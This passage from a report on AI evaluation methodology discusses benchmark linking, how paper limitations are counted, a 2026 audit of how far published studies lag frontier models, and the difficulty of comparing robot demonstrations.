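All the open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon from METR. Most of the closed models had a time horizon and no compute estimate, including every closed model in the sample from 2026. Because the gaps are not random, a trend line fitted to the seven models with both figures may be a poor guide to the models that matter most now. Those seven are older models whose developers happened to disclose enough information, or whose compute outsiders could estimate.

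The measurements also came from very few sources. Costa counted 71 substantive quantitative events, mostly benchmark results, and 52 of them (73.2 percent) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those 52 appear to be two figures for each of 26 models rather than separate tests, since METR reports both the task length at which a model succeeds half the time and the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time.

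To measure this concentration, Costa squared each source's share of the events and added up the squares. METR contributes 0.732², or about 0.536, and the other 15 sources bring the total to 0.542. Dividing 1 by this total gives 1.85, so the record is about as varied as if slightly fewer than two sources had contributed equally. Costa did not mean this as a criticism of METR, whose careful documentation made the audit possible. But if METR's tasks favoured one kind of model, the record would contain little other data that could reveal it.

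### Linking an old benchmark to a new one

Benchmarks wear out. Once most systems score close to the maximum, researchers move on to a harder test, and the old series stops. To continue the trend, someone has to work out what a score on the old test would be worth on the new one. The usual way is to find systems that have taken both tests and fit a line:

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score) + error.

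Here g is a transformation that puts the scores on a suitable scale. For time horizons, Costa used the base-2 logarithm, so one unit is one doubling. The slope β matters most. If β is 1, the new version multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor. All the horizons might become 20 percent longer, but the rate of growth stays the same. If β is greater than 1, the differences between models are larger on the new version, and so is the apparent rate of progress.

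METR replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon test with version 1.1, and seven systems in the audit had results on both. Plotting the logarithm of their new horizons against the logarithm of their old ones gave a slope of 1.206. At that slope, a fourfold gap between two models' horizons on the old version would be about a 4^1.206 = 5.3-fold gap on the new one, and a doubling time of six months would become about five months for the same models. An analyst who used version 1.0 for early models and version 1.1 for later ones, without linking the two scales, could mistake part of this difference for an acceleration in AI.

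The slope is imprecise because it is estimated from only seven systems. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the six months could become anything from 4.3 to 5.9. Costa's method also treats the old scores as exact, but they contain errors. Such errors usually make a slope look flatter than it is, so the real effect may be somewhat larger.

The choice of g can change the conclusion. Costa compared MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models tested on both. With plain percentages the slope was 1.31, which suggests that the new test spreads the models further apart. With the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, the slope was 0.98, and the spread looked the same on both tests. The logit is a more natural choice for scores that cannot exceed 100 percent, but Costa warned that this alone does not make it correct. MMLU-Pro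 also has different questions and requires more reasoning, so it may not measure the same thing as MMLU.

With so few systems in common, a change in slope would have to be about 25 percent or more for an analyst to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Detecting a 10 percent change would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions, if scores were as noisy and spread out as in these two cases. Costa recommends choosing these systems in advance, from different model families and across the full range of old scores. Closed models have to be tested soon after the new benchmark version comes out, because outsiders can no longer test a model once its developer withdraws it.

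## How reported limitations are recorded and counted

A table of benchmark scores leaves out most of the conditions and failures that researchers describe alongside their results. Elliott looked for such limits in his magazine articles but never published a count. Since then, researchers have counted them in thousands of papers, mostly with the help of language models. These counts are hard to interpret because people use "limitation" to mean at least four different things.

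### Four kinds of limitation

Suppose a paper about an imaginary kitchen robot contains this passage:

> The robot loaded 46 of 50 plates into a dishwasher. All the plates were the same model and lay flat on an empty counter. The robot dropped the four plates that were wet. We tested one robot in one kitchen. As with any learned system, errors may occur in other settings.

A careful coder would give each sentence after the opening one a different label:

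| Statement | Kind of limitation | What it tells a reader about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Identical plates, flat on an empty counter | Condition under which the system worked | The success applies to this arrangement |
| Dropped the four wet plates | Failure observed in tests | It has trouble with wet plates |
| One robot in one kitchen | Weakness of the study | Other robots or kitchens might give other results |
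| Errors may occur in other settings | General disclaimer | Almost nothing |

If the record includes the test conditions, this robot belongs at level 1 of the OECD's vision scale (a single task in a tightly controlled setting), because it loaded all 46 dry plates. If the coder leaves out the conditions, the entry becomes "loads plates into a dishwasher, 92 percent success." Most readers would then picture an ordinary kitchen with bowls, stacks and puddles, and would probably put the robot at level 2.

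A coder can also understate the robot's ability by recording an untested case as a failure. The researchers used only one model of plate, and nobody knows whether the robot could have handled others, so the entry "cannot handle plates of different sizes" is unsupported.

This mistake would be easy to make on a large scale, because most of the limitations in real papers concern what the researchers did not test. In *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI*, Pang, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) read 153 papers involving language models, published between 2020 and 2024 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. In 139, the researchers acknowledged a threat to their study's validity, such as having few participants. Only 65 papers mentioned a weakness in the language model's performance, and 26 of those included statements that the model makes mistakes, with no indication of which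 ones.

The same imbalance appears in research on language processing. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,067 limitations sections from papers at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences in the field. Among full-length ACL papers from 2021 to 2025, 63 percent reported a limit on scope, and 7.5 percent reported a limitation that the study classed as empirical underperformance. A typical limit on scope is that the team tested only small models, so the findings may not hold for larger ones. This is useful to anyone applying the findings, but it is not evidence that larger models share a problem found in small ones.

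### Disclosure before and after the rules

How often researchers disclose limitations depends heavily on where and when they publish. In *Decoding Large-Language Models*, Kaya and Ghosh (2024) reviewed 61 influential papers from 2016 to 2023 that met a threshold of 150 citations. They reported that 26 of the papers (43 percent) explicitly acknowledged limitations or ethical considerations, and 16 of those 26 named a weakness in performance.

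The 43 percent figure is probably too low. The review's table of limitations lists 26 papers but omits the one that introduced GPT-3. Yet Kaya and Ghosh's text describes weaknesses that the GPT-3 paper reported, including how inefficiently the model learned from its training data.

At CHI, 145 of the 153 papers had a section with "limitations" in its title. This figure isn't directly comparable with Kaya and Ghosh's, because they covered earlier years and chose papers for their influence, many of which introduced a model or a training method. Estimates from other sciences vary just as widely. *BAGELS* (Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2007 study that found limitations in 17 percent of articles in leading journals, and a 2012 study that found them in 73 percent of biomedical papers.

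Language processing conferences have made a limitations section compulsory. EMNLP did so in 2022 and ACL in 2023, and ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system for the field's main conferences, adopted the rule in December 2023. Before the rule, fewer than 10 percent of papers had a separate limitations section. The share was 97.8 percent at EMNLP 2022 and 100 percent at EMNLP 2025. Thaeprasit and colleagues found that only 95 of the 15,944 papers accepted under the rule lacked the section, and in 50 of those the researchers had discussed limitations elsewhere.

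The rule sharply increased the number of recorded limits. In 2020, at most 10 in 100 papers had a limitations section, and each section contained at most 1.9 kinds of limit on average, or no more than 19 per 100 papers. In 2025, nearly every paper had a section, with about 2.9 kinds of limit on average, or roughly 290 per 100 papers. The count therefore rose at least fifteenfold in five years, while language models improved greatly.

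The content of these sections changed too. Limits on scope appeared in about 30 percent of them in 2020 and over 65 percent in 2025. Scope overtook "methodological constraints" as the most common kind of limit at almost exactly the time of EMNLP 2022. Thaeprasit and colleagues warned that the rule may not be the cause, because researchers were adopting large language models in the same period.

There are two further reasons for caution. The published percentages imply that the 2020 figure comes from only 77 sections, all written voluntarily by people who may have had a particular limitation to report. Human coders also found the category that declined, methodological constraints, hard to apply. Their agreement was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for scope, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

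A compulsory section can also contain no limitation. Thaeprasit and colleagues found 90 such papers in 2025, 1.4 percent of the total. In some, the researchers wrote only that they might extend the work to other cases, leaving readers to infer that they had not yet done so. Faizullah, Urlana and Mishra (2024) noticed the same habit when they manually checked 60 papers for *LimGen*. They also found that in over half of the papers, the stated limitation was hard to infer from the rest of the text. A reviewer who skips the section will therefore often miss information that appears nowhere else in the paper.

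### A survey of papers about limits

Some papers are about the failures of language models, rather than mentioning limits in a few sentences at the end. In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to count these papers. They collected 245,835 papers from January 2022 to March 2025, most from four computing categories on arXiv and 18,578 from conferences and a journal. They labelled this second group "ACL," although it includes ICLR, a general machine-learning conference.

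They first kept only papers with at least one of 90 keywords in the title or abstract, which left 64,110. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then rated each abstract from 0 to 5 on how much it discussed the limits of language models. A rating of 2 meant a brief mention, perhaps to justify a new method. The 14,648 papers that scored 3 or more counted as limitations research.

To check the model's ratings, two professors and two students rated 445 abstracts by hand, although one student rated 195 of these alone. Agreement was 0.75 among the human raters and 0.74 between the model and their final ratings, on a measure that penalises large differences more than small ones. The model tended to rate too high, and both it and the human raters often confused neighbouring ratings such as 2 and 3.

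That confusion matters because the total depends so much on the cut-off:

| Lowest rating that counts | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 39,369 |
| 3 (used in the survey) | 14,648 |
| 4 | 7,317 |

Kostikova and colleagues then sorted the 14,648 papers by topic in two ways. One method, HDBSCAN with BERTopic, converted the passages about limitations into numerical vectors, grouped nearby vectors, and put each paper in at most one group. The other, LlooM, used a language model to generate topics and match them to each paper, so a paper could have several. Two experts checked a sample of 110 papers and mostly agreed with the groupings, more so for ACL papers than for arXiv papers.

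Limitations research grew from about 10 percent of language-model papers in early 2022 to over 30 percent in early 2025. Kostikova and colleagues named reasoning as the most studied limitation. Reasoning ranked clearly first among the ACL papers, at 36 percent by one method and 26 percent by the other. Among the arXiv papers, it ranked third by one method, behind social bias and security, and second by the other, behind a very broad topic called trustworthiness.

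Topics shifted more on arXiv. The share of limitations papers about models that handle images as well as text rose from about 2 percent to nearly 10 percent, and the shares about security and alignment (getting models to follow human values and safety rules) also rose. The share about generalization, or how well models perform on unfamiliar material, fell from around 35 to 20 percent, and the share about bias and fairness fell from a peak near 25 percent to about 13 percent.

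In the ACL group, the only statistically significant change was a rise in work on long texts, from about 2 percent to a peak of 10 percent. Even this rise is doubtful, because LlooM found 13 topics in the group, and if none had a real trend, there would still be a nearly even chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent test. The other sorting method showed no rise. The ACL group may look more stable than the arXiv group partly because it had fewer limitations papers (2,387 against 12,261), which made real shifts harder to detect.

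### More papers about failures, better systems

These figures, like other paper counts, measure researchers' attention, so Kostikova and colleagues cautioned against reading them as a sign that language models were getting worse or that their problems were growing.

Growth in use alone can produce such a rise. Suppose people use a system 1,000 times and it fails 20 percent of the time, which gives 200 failures. A better version fails 10 percent of the time, but people use it 10,000 times, which gives 1,000 failures. Researchers have five times as many failures to write about, even though the failure rate has halved. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought in many new users, and several of the topics in the survey grew sharply in 2023.

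New abilities also give researchers new limitations to report. Hardly anyone studied how language models misread photographs until the models could take photographs as input. Much of the growth in papers about images and long texts is probably due to models having recently become able to handle them.

Venue rules that require a limitations section have less to do with this trend, because Kostikova and colleagues used only titles and abstracts. This requirement may have affected their count indirectly by making researchers and referees more used to discussing failures. The rules are a much larger problem for anyone who counts limitations in full papers.

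Reasoning was among the most studied weaknesses up to early 2025, but Fable 5.2 has since formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Researchers may concentrate on a weakness because they think they can fix it. If so, a growing number of papers on a weakness could be a sign that it will not last.

### Can language models collect the limits?

Software can extract the limitations that researchers state fairly easily, especially from a compulsory section with a standard heading. Al Azher and colleagues collected the limitations sections of 500 ACL papers by hand and compared them with the text their software extracted. The word overlap was about 85 percent for papers from 2023 and 87 percent for papers from 2024. This shows that the software found the right passages, but the comparison didn't test whether it could interpret them correctly.

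Deciding how many limitations a passage contains is harder. Al Azher and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to divide the text and got an average of eight limitations per paper. Thaeprasit and colleagues found about three, because they counted distinct kinds of limitation rather than separate statements. Two totals from the same literature can therefore differ by more than a factor of two even when both are correct.

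A language model can also sort reported limitations into types reasonably well. Thaeprasit and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro code papers that people had also coded, and its F1 score was 0.80 out of 1. Adding the model as an extra coder raised overall agreement only from 0.644 to 0.647, so its coding differed from people's about as much as theirs differed from one another's.

The model was less good at recognizing new kinds of limitation. When the human coders had decided that a statement needed a new category, the model proposed one 61 percent of the time. It usually put the rest in an existing category that the researchers found acceptable, and missed only 4 percent entirely. This weakness is a problem for forecasters because a limitation that nobody has described before may be the most interesting one in the collection.

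Finding a limitation that the researchers did not state is a different task. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, tested it by planting flaws in good papers, such as by removing an important comparison or replacing a suitable dataset with an unsuitable one. When human experts judged the answers on a sample of 100 papers, people had found 82 percent of the flaws and GPT-4o had found 46 percent, or 62 percent with access to related papers. A group of cooperating agents built on the smaller GPT-4o mini found about 73 percent, also with access to related papers.

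These models are from 2024, and today's are far more capable. A more recent test, *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026), found that most frontier models extracted data from research articles well when an expert had written the prompt. The models' own prompts worked almost as well. The models could still struggle with scientific context and nuance, and when agents searched for the literature on their own, they missed references or invented them. Romanov and colleagues recommend repeating each extraction with several models and having researchers settle any disagreements.

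Flaws that a model finds should go in a separate column from the limitations that researchers report. Otherwise, the count of reported limitations will rise when a better model finds more flaws in the same papers, even though the researchers reported no more of them.

### Limits that expire

Reported limitations go out of date, just as test scores do. Bowman (2021) gives a well-known example in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. In 2017, Jia and Liang altered the passages in a reading test in a way that confused software but not people. On one version of the altered test, the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019, a newer system, XLNet, scored 69 on that version. Yet an award-winning paper from 2020 used the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems."

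Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, a model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96 percent. A reviewer of such papers will compare the successes of the newest systems with the failures of older ones, and may wrongly conclude that the successes are not real.

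The review by Kaya and Ghosh has a similar problem. It describes working with few or no training examples as a persisting challenge for language models, and cites the 2019 GPT-2 paper's judgement that the model's performance without examples was "far from usable." Kaya and Ghosh acknowledge that this weakness may be less relevant to newer models.

Some researchers expect the limitations they report to fade with newer models. One team in the CHI review wrote that some of its findings about GPT-3.5 might not be as prevalent with GPT-4. Pang and colleagues worried that such remarks pass responsibility for a study's validity to the companies that build the models. But the remarks are quite useful for a record of capabilities, because later readers can see exactly which findings to test again.

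Whether and how a reported limitation expires depends on its kind. A condition that a system needed in order to work expires when a newer system works without it, and a failure expires when a newer system passes the same test. A weakness of the study, such as having only 12 participants, never expires, although a larger experiment can replace the original. A general disclaimer cannot expire because it contains no definite claim.

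Some failures also need a note on how the researchers chose the test. Bowman points out that a model will score zero on a test made up entirely of questions it got wrong, however good the model is. That score results from the selection and doesn't measure the model's ability.

A dated record of limits would have to keep all of this together. For the imaginary robot's trouble with wet plates, with a later test added, an entry might look like this:

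| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement in the paper | "The robot dropped the four plates that were wet" |
| Kind | Failure observed in tests |
| System and version | Kitchen robot, version 1 |
| Date of test | March 2025 |
| Conditions | Identical plates, flat on an empty counter |
| Result | 4 failures in 4 attempts |
| Choice of test cases | Plates were wet by accident |
| Latest retest | Version 2 loaded 48 of 50 wet plates, May 2026 |
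| Status | Applies to version 1; removed for version 2 under the same conditions |

For a language model, the entry would also need the elicitation settings, which published studies often leave out. The old entry should stay after a later test shows the limit is gone, because the time between the two tests gives an upper bound on how long the problem took to solve. If nobody has repeated the test, the status should be "not retested," with the date of the last test, rather than "still applies."

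## The 2026 audit of which models published studies test

A dated record of limits is possible only if papers state which model the researchers tested, when, and with what settings. Gringras and Salahshoor checked how often papers do so, and how far the tested models were behind the best ones. They posted their audit in May 2026 and revised it in September.

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a free index of research in all fields, for papers from January 2022 to 1 April 2026 that used terms such as "large language model," "ChatGPT" or "Claude." Of the 112,303 papers they found, they kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named, released language model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. The audit concentrates on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. About a third of the papers kept are medical, but more than a third fall outside all five fields.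 The researchers labelled these "other" and included them in the overall figures.

### How the gap works

The papers cover thousands of different tasks, so their scores can't show which models were behind. Gringras and Salahshoor instead looked up each model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Epoch AI calculates the index with a statistical model in which each AI model has a single level of ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. In the usual form of such a model, the expected score is

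score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D))),

where A is the AI model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Many models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, so Epoch AI can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together, which also links old benchmarks to new ones.

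Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

A paper's gap is the ECI of the best publicly available model on the evaluation date, minus the ECI of the strongest model that the researchers tested. Suppose a team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an older model in September 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an ECI of 142.0, and the best public model that month was GPT-5, so the gap is

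150 − 142.0 = 8.0 points.

The older model makes no difference, but the evaluation date matters a great deal. If the team had run the same test in May 2025, the best public model would have been OpenAI's o3, which Epoch AI scored at 146.76, and the gap would have been only about 4.8 points.

### Older models, weaker siblings and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divided the problem into three components. The first, temporal lag, arises when researchers test a model that newer ones have overtaken.

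Tier lag arises when researchers test a weaker model even though its developer already offers a stronger one from the same family, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o is available. The stronger model counts only if it was released within 90 days of the tested model. In the 4,014 papers that qualified, the median tier lag was 12.63 points. It could not have been negative, because a paper qualified only if a stronger model existed. The median also depends heavily on one release date. In 2,588 of these papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which came out exactly 90 days apart by the audit's dates. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 puts them 91 days apart, just outside the limit, and using that date lowers the median to 8.54.

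The third component, configuration underspecification, means that a paper leaves out elicitation settings. It isn't measured in ECI points, so Gringras and Salahshoor counted how often papers reported each setting.

### Ten points behind, on average ten months

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate one. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap is about ten months of progress. By Epoch AI's rough conversion, it is about two doublings of the time horizon, so the best model could handle tasks about four times as long.

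Researchers tested the best model available in about one paper in six. The median gap between the tested model and the best one was 3.09 points in scientific reasoning and 12.63 in education. It was 2.91 points for arXiv preprints and 12.63 for journal articles.

The gap grew by 4.07 points a year, about a third of the frontier's own rate. In other words, the models in published studies improved about two-thirds as fast as the best models did. But the growth was not steady:

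| Year of publication | Median gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 12.63 |
| 2024 | 2.21 |
| 2025 and early 2026 | 14.01 |

The history of GPT-4 probably explains most of this pattern. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. The most common model in papers from 2023 was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is 12.63 points below GPT-4. By 2024 the most common model was GPT-4, and many of those papers reported tests from when it was still the best model or close to it. In 2025 researchers still mostly used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, although new reasoning models were far ahead. The gap therefore depends on when developers make large advances as well as on researchers' habits, so a linear trend would predict its next few years poorly.

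### Positive and negative findings

The data did not support the hypothesis, which Gringras and Salahshoor had registered in advance, that papers reporting failures of AI tend to rely on older models. After adjustment for field, year and journal, the gap was 0.29 points smaller in papers with negative conclusions than in papers with positive ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger.

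The audit also compared papers within subsets. Negative papers had larger gaps among journal articles and among papers from 2024, but smaller gaps among arXiv preprints. The audit made 14 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so a few apparent effects are to be expected by chance. This evidence gives no reason to think that papers reporting failures tested older models than papers reporting successes.

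### What papers say about settings

Of the 1,044 papers whose main model had a reasoning mode, only 2.2 percent gave its status, on or off, in the abstract. Abstracts are short, so the full text is a fairer test. Gringras and Salahshoor could retrieve it for 4,766 papers, about a quarter of the total, and found these rates among the papers to which each setting applied:

| Information in the full text | Papers that gave it (%) |
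|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9 |
| Reasoning mode on or off | 21.2 |
| Evaluation date | 18.4 |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6 |
| All the settings that applied | 1.2 |

The last figure rose from 0.6 percent in 2023 to 3.0 percent in 2026. None of the 705 education papers reported every setting that applied.

These omissions also affect how to read the gap. For each benchmark, Epoch AI uses the highest score a model has reached under any settings. A team that tested GPT-5 with its reasoning mode off would be credited with GPT-5's highest scores, so the gap in points would understate how far behind the tested system was.

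Gringras and Salahshoor illustrated how much settings might matter with SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software faults. They started from a public score of 80.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated that nine successive downgrades, such as removing tools and using a weaker model, would reduce it to 9.9 percent. This estimate is rough because only three of the nine effects were measured directly on that benchmark, and each of those measurements also involved a change of model version. The other six were estimated from related comparisons. Multiplying all nine also assumes that they act independently, although good prompting can partly make up for missing tools.

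### From one model to "AI"

Testing an old or weak model does little harm if readers know the result is about that model. In an estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts, however, the researchers stated their conclusion about AI or language models in general. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23 percent with each later year of publication.

The 52.5 percent is a corrected figure. The language model that read the abstracts put only about 42 percent in this category. Compared with human coding, it recognised about 76 percent of the general conclusions and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the specific ones. If p is the true share, then

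0.42 ≈ 0.76p + 0.05(1 − p),

which gives p ≈ 0.52. Gringras and Salahshoor used a more elaborate version of this correction. The result depends somewhat on whose judgement serves as the standard: it is 50.2 percent with one human coder's labels and 58.6 percent with the other's.

The audit counts general conclusions the same way whether or not they are careless. A team that tested ten leading models has a much better basis for one than a team that tested GPT-4o mini with a single prompt.

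In 1,897 of the 12,668 papers, or about 15 percent, the main model was listed only as "ChatGPT," with no version, so it could not be identified with confidence. Gringras and Salahshoor treated these as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, which is too harsh for many papers because ChatGPT has since run on much better models. They found the real model in the full text of 189 such papers, and the rule had made the gap too large in 119 of them and never too small. When they instead chose the most likely model for each date, the overall median fell to 9.01, but this rule often errs in the other direction by assigning a newer model than the researchers had used. When they assumed that researchers had always used the best version available, the median fell to 2.21.

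Excluding all 2,659 papers that name ChatGPT without a version, including those where it was not the main model, gives a median of 7.49.

### The missing evaluation dates

More than four-fifths of the papers with full text omit the evaluation date. Reporting is better in leading medical journals, where an earlier review by Ko and colleagues found the date in about half of 159 papers.

For papers without a stated date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. A paper published on 15 March 2026 would get a test date of 16 September 2025. The choice of 180 days strongly affects the result:

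| Assumed days from test to publication | Median gap | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The gap is positive and growing in every row, but the largest is almost four times the smallest. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and an ECI score, the median was 3.52, a third of the headline figure.

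One likely cause is that 180 days is too short for journal articles. Gringras and Salahshoor chose it because it is close to the typical time between submission and publication. But researchers run their tests before they submit, and may then spend months on analysis and writing. If the true delay is nearer to a year, the rule compares the models they tested with competitors that did not exist when the tests were run. The 365-day row, at 3.83, is very close to the result for papers with stated dates. For preprints, 180 days may well be too long, which would make their gap look smaller than it was.

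The papers with stated dates may also differ from the rest. Researchers who record the date may be more careful and choose better models. These papers also come only from the quarter of papers with retrievable full text, which contains relatively many from 2023 and 2024, and the median gap in 2024 was very small. The mix of fields differs too, since medical researchers gave a date in 28 percent of papers and coding researchers in 5 percent. Applying the 180-day rule to the 746 papers as well could separate these explanations. If their median rose to around 10, the rule would explain the difference, and if it stayed near 3.5, the difference would come from the papers themselves.

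The 10.45 figure is therefore probably too high as a measure of how far behind researchers were when they ran their tests. The 14.84 in the top row may be more useful to someone reading a new paper, because it is close to the gap on the day of publication and hardly depends on guesses about when the tests took place.

### A language model as coder

DeepSeek's V4 Flash model selected the papers to include and recorded information from their abstracts. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to use OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini but switched because V4 Flash cost about 7 percent as much per token.

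To check the coding, the two of them independently read 450 papers that GPT-5.4 mini had selected. They both accepted only 177 as proper evaluations, and the number rose to 231 after a language model settled their disagreements under Gringras's direction. About half of the selected papers therefore did not meet the audit's criteria. This shows how hard the criteria are to apply, but it does not measure the error in the final collection, which V4 Flash selected. When V4 Flash and two larger models judged the same 150 papers, their agreement on which to include was only 0.41 to 0.64 out of 1, after allowing for chance.

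The human coders also disagreed about which model was a paper's main one. Their agreement was 0.68, and the registered plan required them to stop and revise the procedure if it fell below 0.80. They continued because the check they ran at the time used a more lenient comparison and gave 0.90. They disclose this, and the effect seems modest. The median gap rises from 10.45 to 14.01 if it is based on the weakest model listed in each paper instead of the strongest.

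The labels for positive and negative conclusions were also slightly less reliable than planned, which is another reason not to read much into the small difference between the two groups.

### The papers that the search missed

A search for model names misses a paper whose title and abstract mention only "a conversational assistant," even if the methods section names GPT-4. To estimate how many such papers there are, Gringras and Salahshoor took two OpenAlex topics, one on language models and one on AI in healthcare. These contained 132,899 papers from 2023 onwards that the search had not found. V4 Flash judged a random sample of 9,379 and accepted 336, or 3.58 percent. At that rate the search had missed about 4,761 eligible papers in the two topics. It had found 7,138, so its share was

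7,138 / (7,138 + 4,761) ≈ 60 percent.

The 40 percent of papers that the audit missed probably do not make the headline gap too large. The models in those papers were a median of 10.7 months behind, if anything slightly more than the 10.3 months for papers in the audit. The check is limited because it covers only two topics and uses the same language model as the audit to decide which papers are eligible. It also doesn't cover research in other languages, which the audit excluded.

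### An old result can still be true

Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge a limit of their measure: "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." A newer model might pass a test that an older one failed, or fail in the same way.

A large gap does not mean that researchers did anything wrong. *Accuracy, readability, and bias of GPT-4o mini responses to oculoplastic patient questions* tests one small model on 33 questions about surgery around the eyes. The researchers collected the answers on 16 September 2024, about two years before they revised the manuscript. They give the date, say that the model may since have changed, and warn against applying the results to other models. Readers can use such a result safely, although it provides very little information about current AI.

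*Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information*, a study of answers about heart failure, is also easy to date. The researchers say they ran the study from February to June 2025, and they give exact versions for several of the six models, such as the November 2024 release of GPT-4o.

### Two other reviews of medical research

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured delay in time instead of capability, using 11,628 records from the medical database PubMed. They counted from a model's release to the paper's publication, so their figure includes the wait for publication, which Gringras and Salahshoor tried to remove. Their measure also doesn't distinguish between a small model and a flagship released on the same day. The two groups used different databases and measures, but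 both found that the gap was growing.

Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, tested the oldest models, with a median age of 21 months at publication, compared with 3 months in preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this more to researchers' choice of model than to the length of trials. They point out that 62 percent of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16 percent of preprints. They also note that among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs.

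Slow research may explain more of the delay than they suggest. For a family still in development, they assumed that researchers had used the newest version available at publication, so a two-year trial that began with an early GPT-4 would appear nearly up to date. A long trial can also end up testing a discontinued family because the developer dropped it during the trial. And the comparison includes only 22 trials of current families.

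They also found that only half of the trials specified the model's version, the lowest rate for any type of original study. But their software read only titles and abstracts, so some of the missing versions may be in the methods sections.

Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, examined how realistic the tests were. They used GPT-5 to help find 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated situations, and only 1,048 used real patient data. Only 19 of the studies with real patient data were prospective randomised trials. At least a quarter of all the studies had a sample smaller than 30.

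OpenAI's models made up 65.7 percent of the models tested, which fits the audit's finding that the most common model was first GPT-3.5 Turbo, then GPT-4, then GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues also found that the models beat people in 33 percent of 1,046 direct comparisons, and that the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had. So a study that reports only the best available model's exam score can have a gap of zero and still reveal little about medical practice.

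### The proposed checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. Researchers would report the exact model version, how they accessed it and when they tested it. They would also explain why they chose that model over others in its family, and name any human or other comparison. Further items cover the reasoning mode, tools, prompts and number of runs. The last item covers whether the conclusion fits the evidence.

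Three of the items form a core, and a journal would reject a paper without review if it lacked any of them:

- the exact model version
- the kind of claim the paper makes, for example about the best AI available or only about a cheaper model
- whether the reasoning mode was on, if the model has one

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that this would take about two sentences in most papers. The core omits the evaluation date, which is strange given how much trouble missing dates caused in the audit. Their separate specification for journals requires papers to give both the model version and the evaluation date, and they acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two. The journal rule is better for working out how old a result is, because a reader who knows the version and the date can look up what else was available at the time.

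A checklist works only if journals enforce it. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for clinical trials of AI, already recommends that researchers state the algorithm's version, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that journals could fix much of the problem by checking for this at submission. Gringras and Salahshoor have released a free tool, FrontierLag, that estimates the gap for a paper from its DOI, a permanent identifier. They plan to repeat the audit in the second quarter of 2028.

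## What published robot demonstrations establish

Much of the published evidence about robots comes from teams testing their own machines in their own laboratories, because checking another team's result takes a similar robot, the same objects, and someone to put everything back after each attempt. A language model's published score is easier to check, since anyone can usually put the same questions to the same version as long as the developer still offers it.

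### Why two robots are hard to compare

In robotics, a policy is the software that turns camera images into movements. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists conditions that affect whether a policy succeeds, including the camera's viewpoint, the wording of the instruction, the starting positions of the robot and the objects, and the height of the table. Policies often fail when these conditions differ from those in training.

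The physical setup of a test can matter more than the choice of policy. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four policies on moving items from one bin to another with the same robot arm. Whether the camera and a bin were on the same side or opposite sides changed one policy's completion rate by 22 percentage points, more than the gap between that policy and the policy closest to it.

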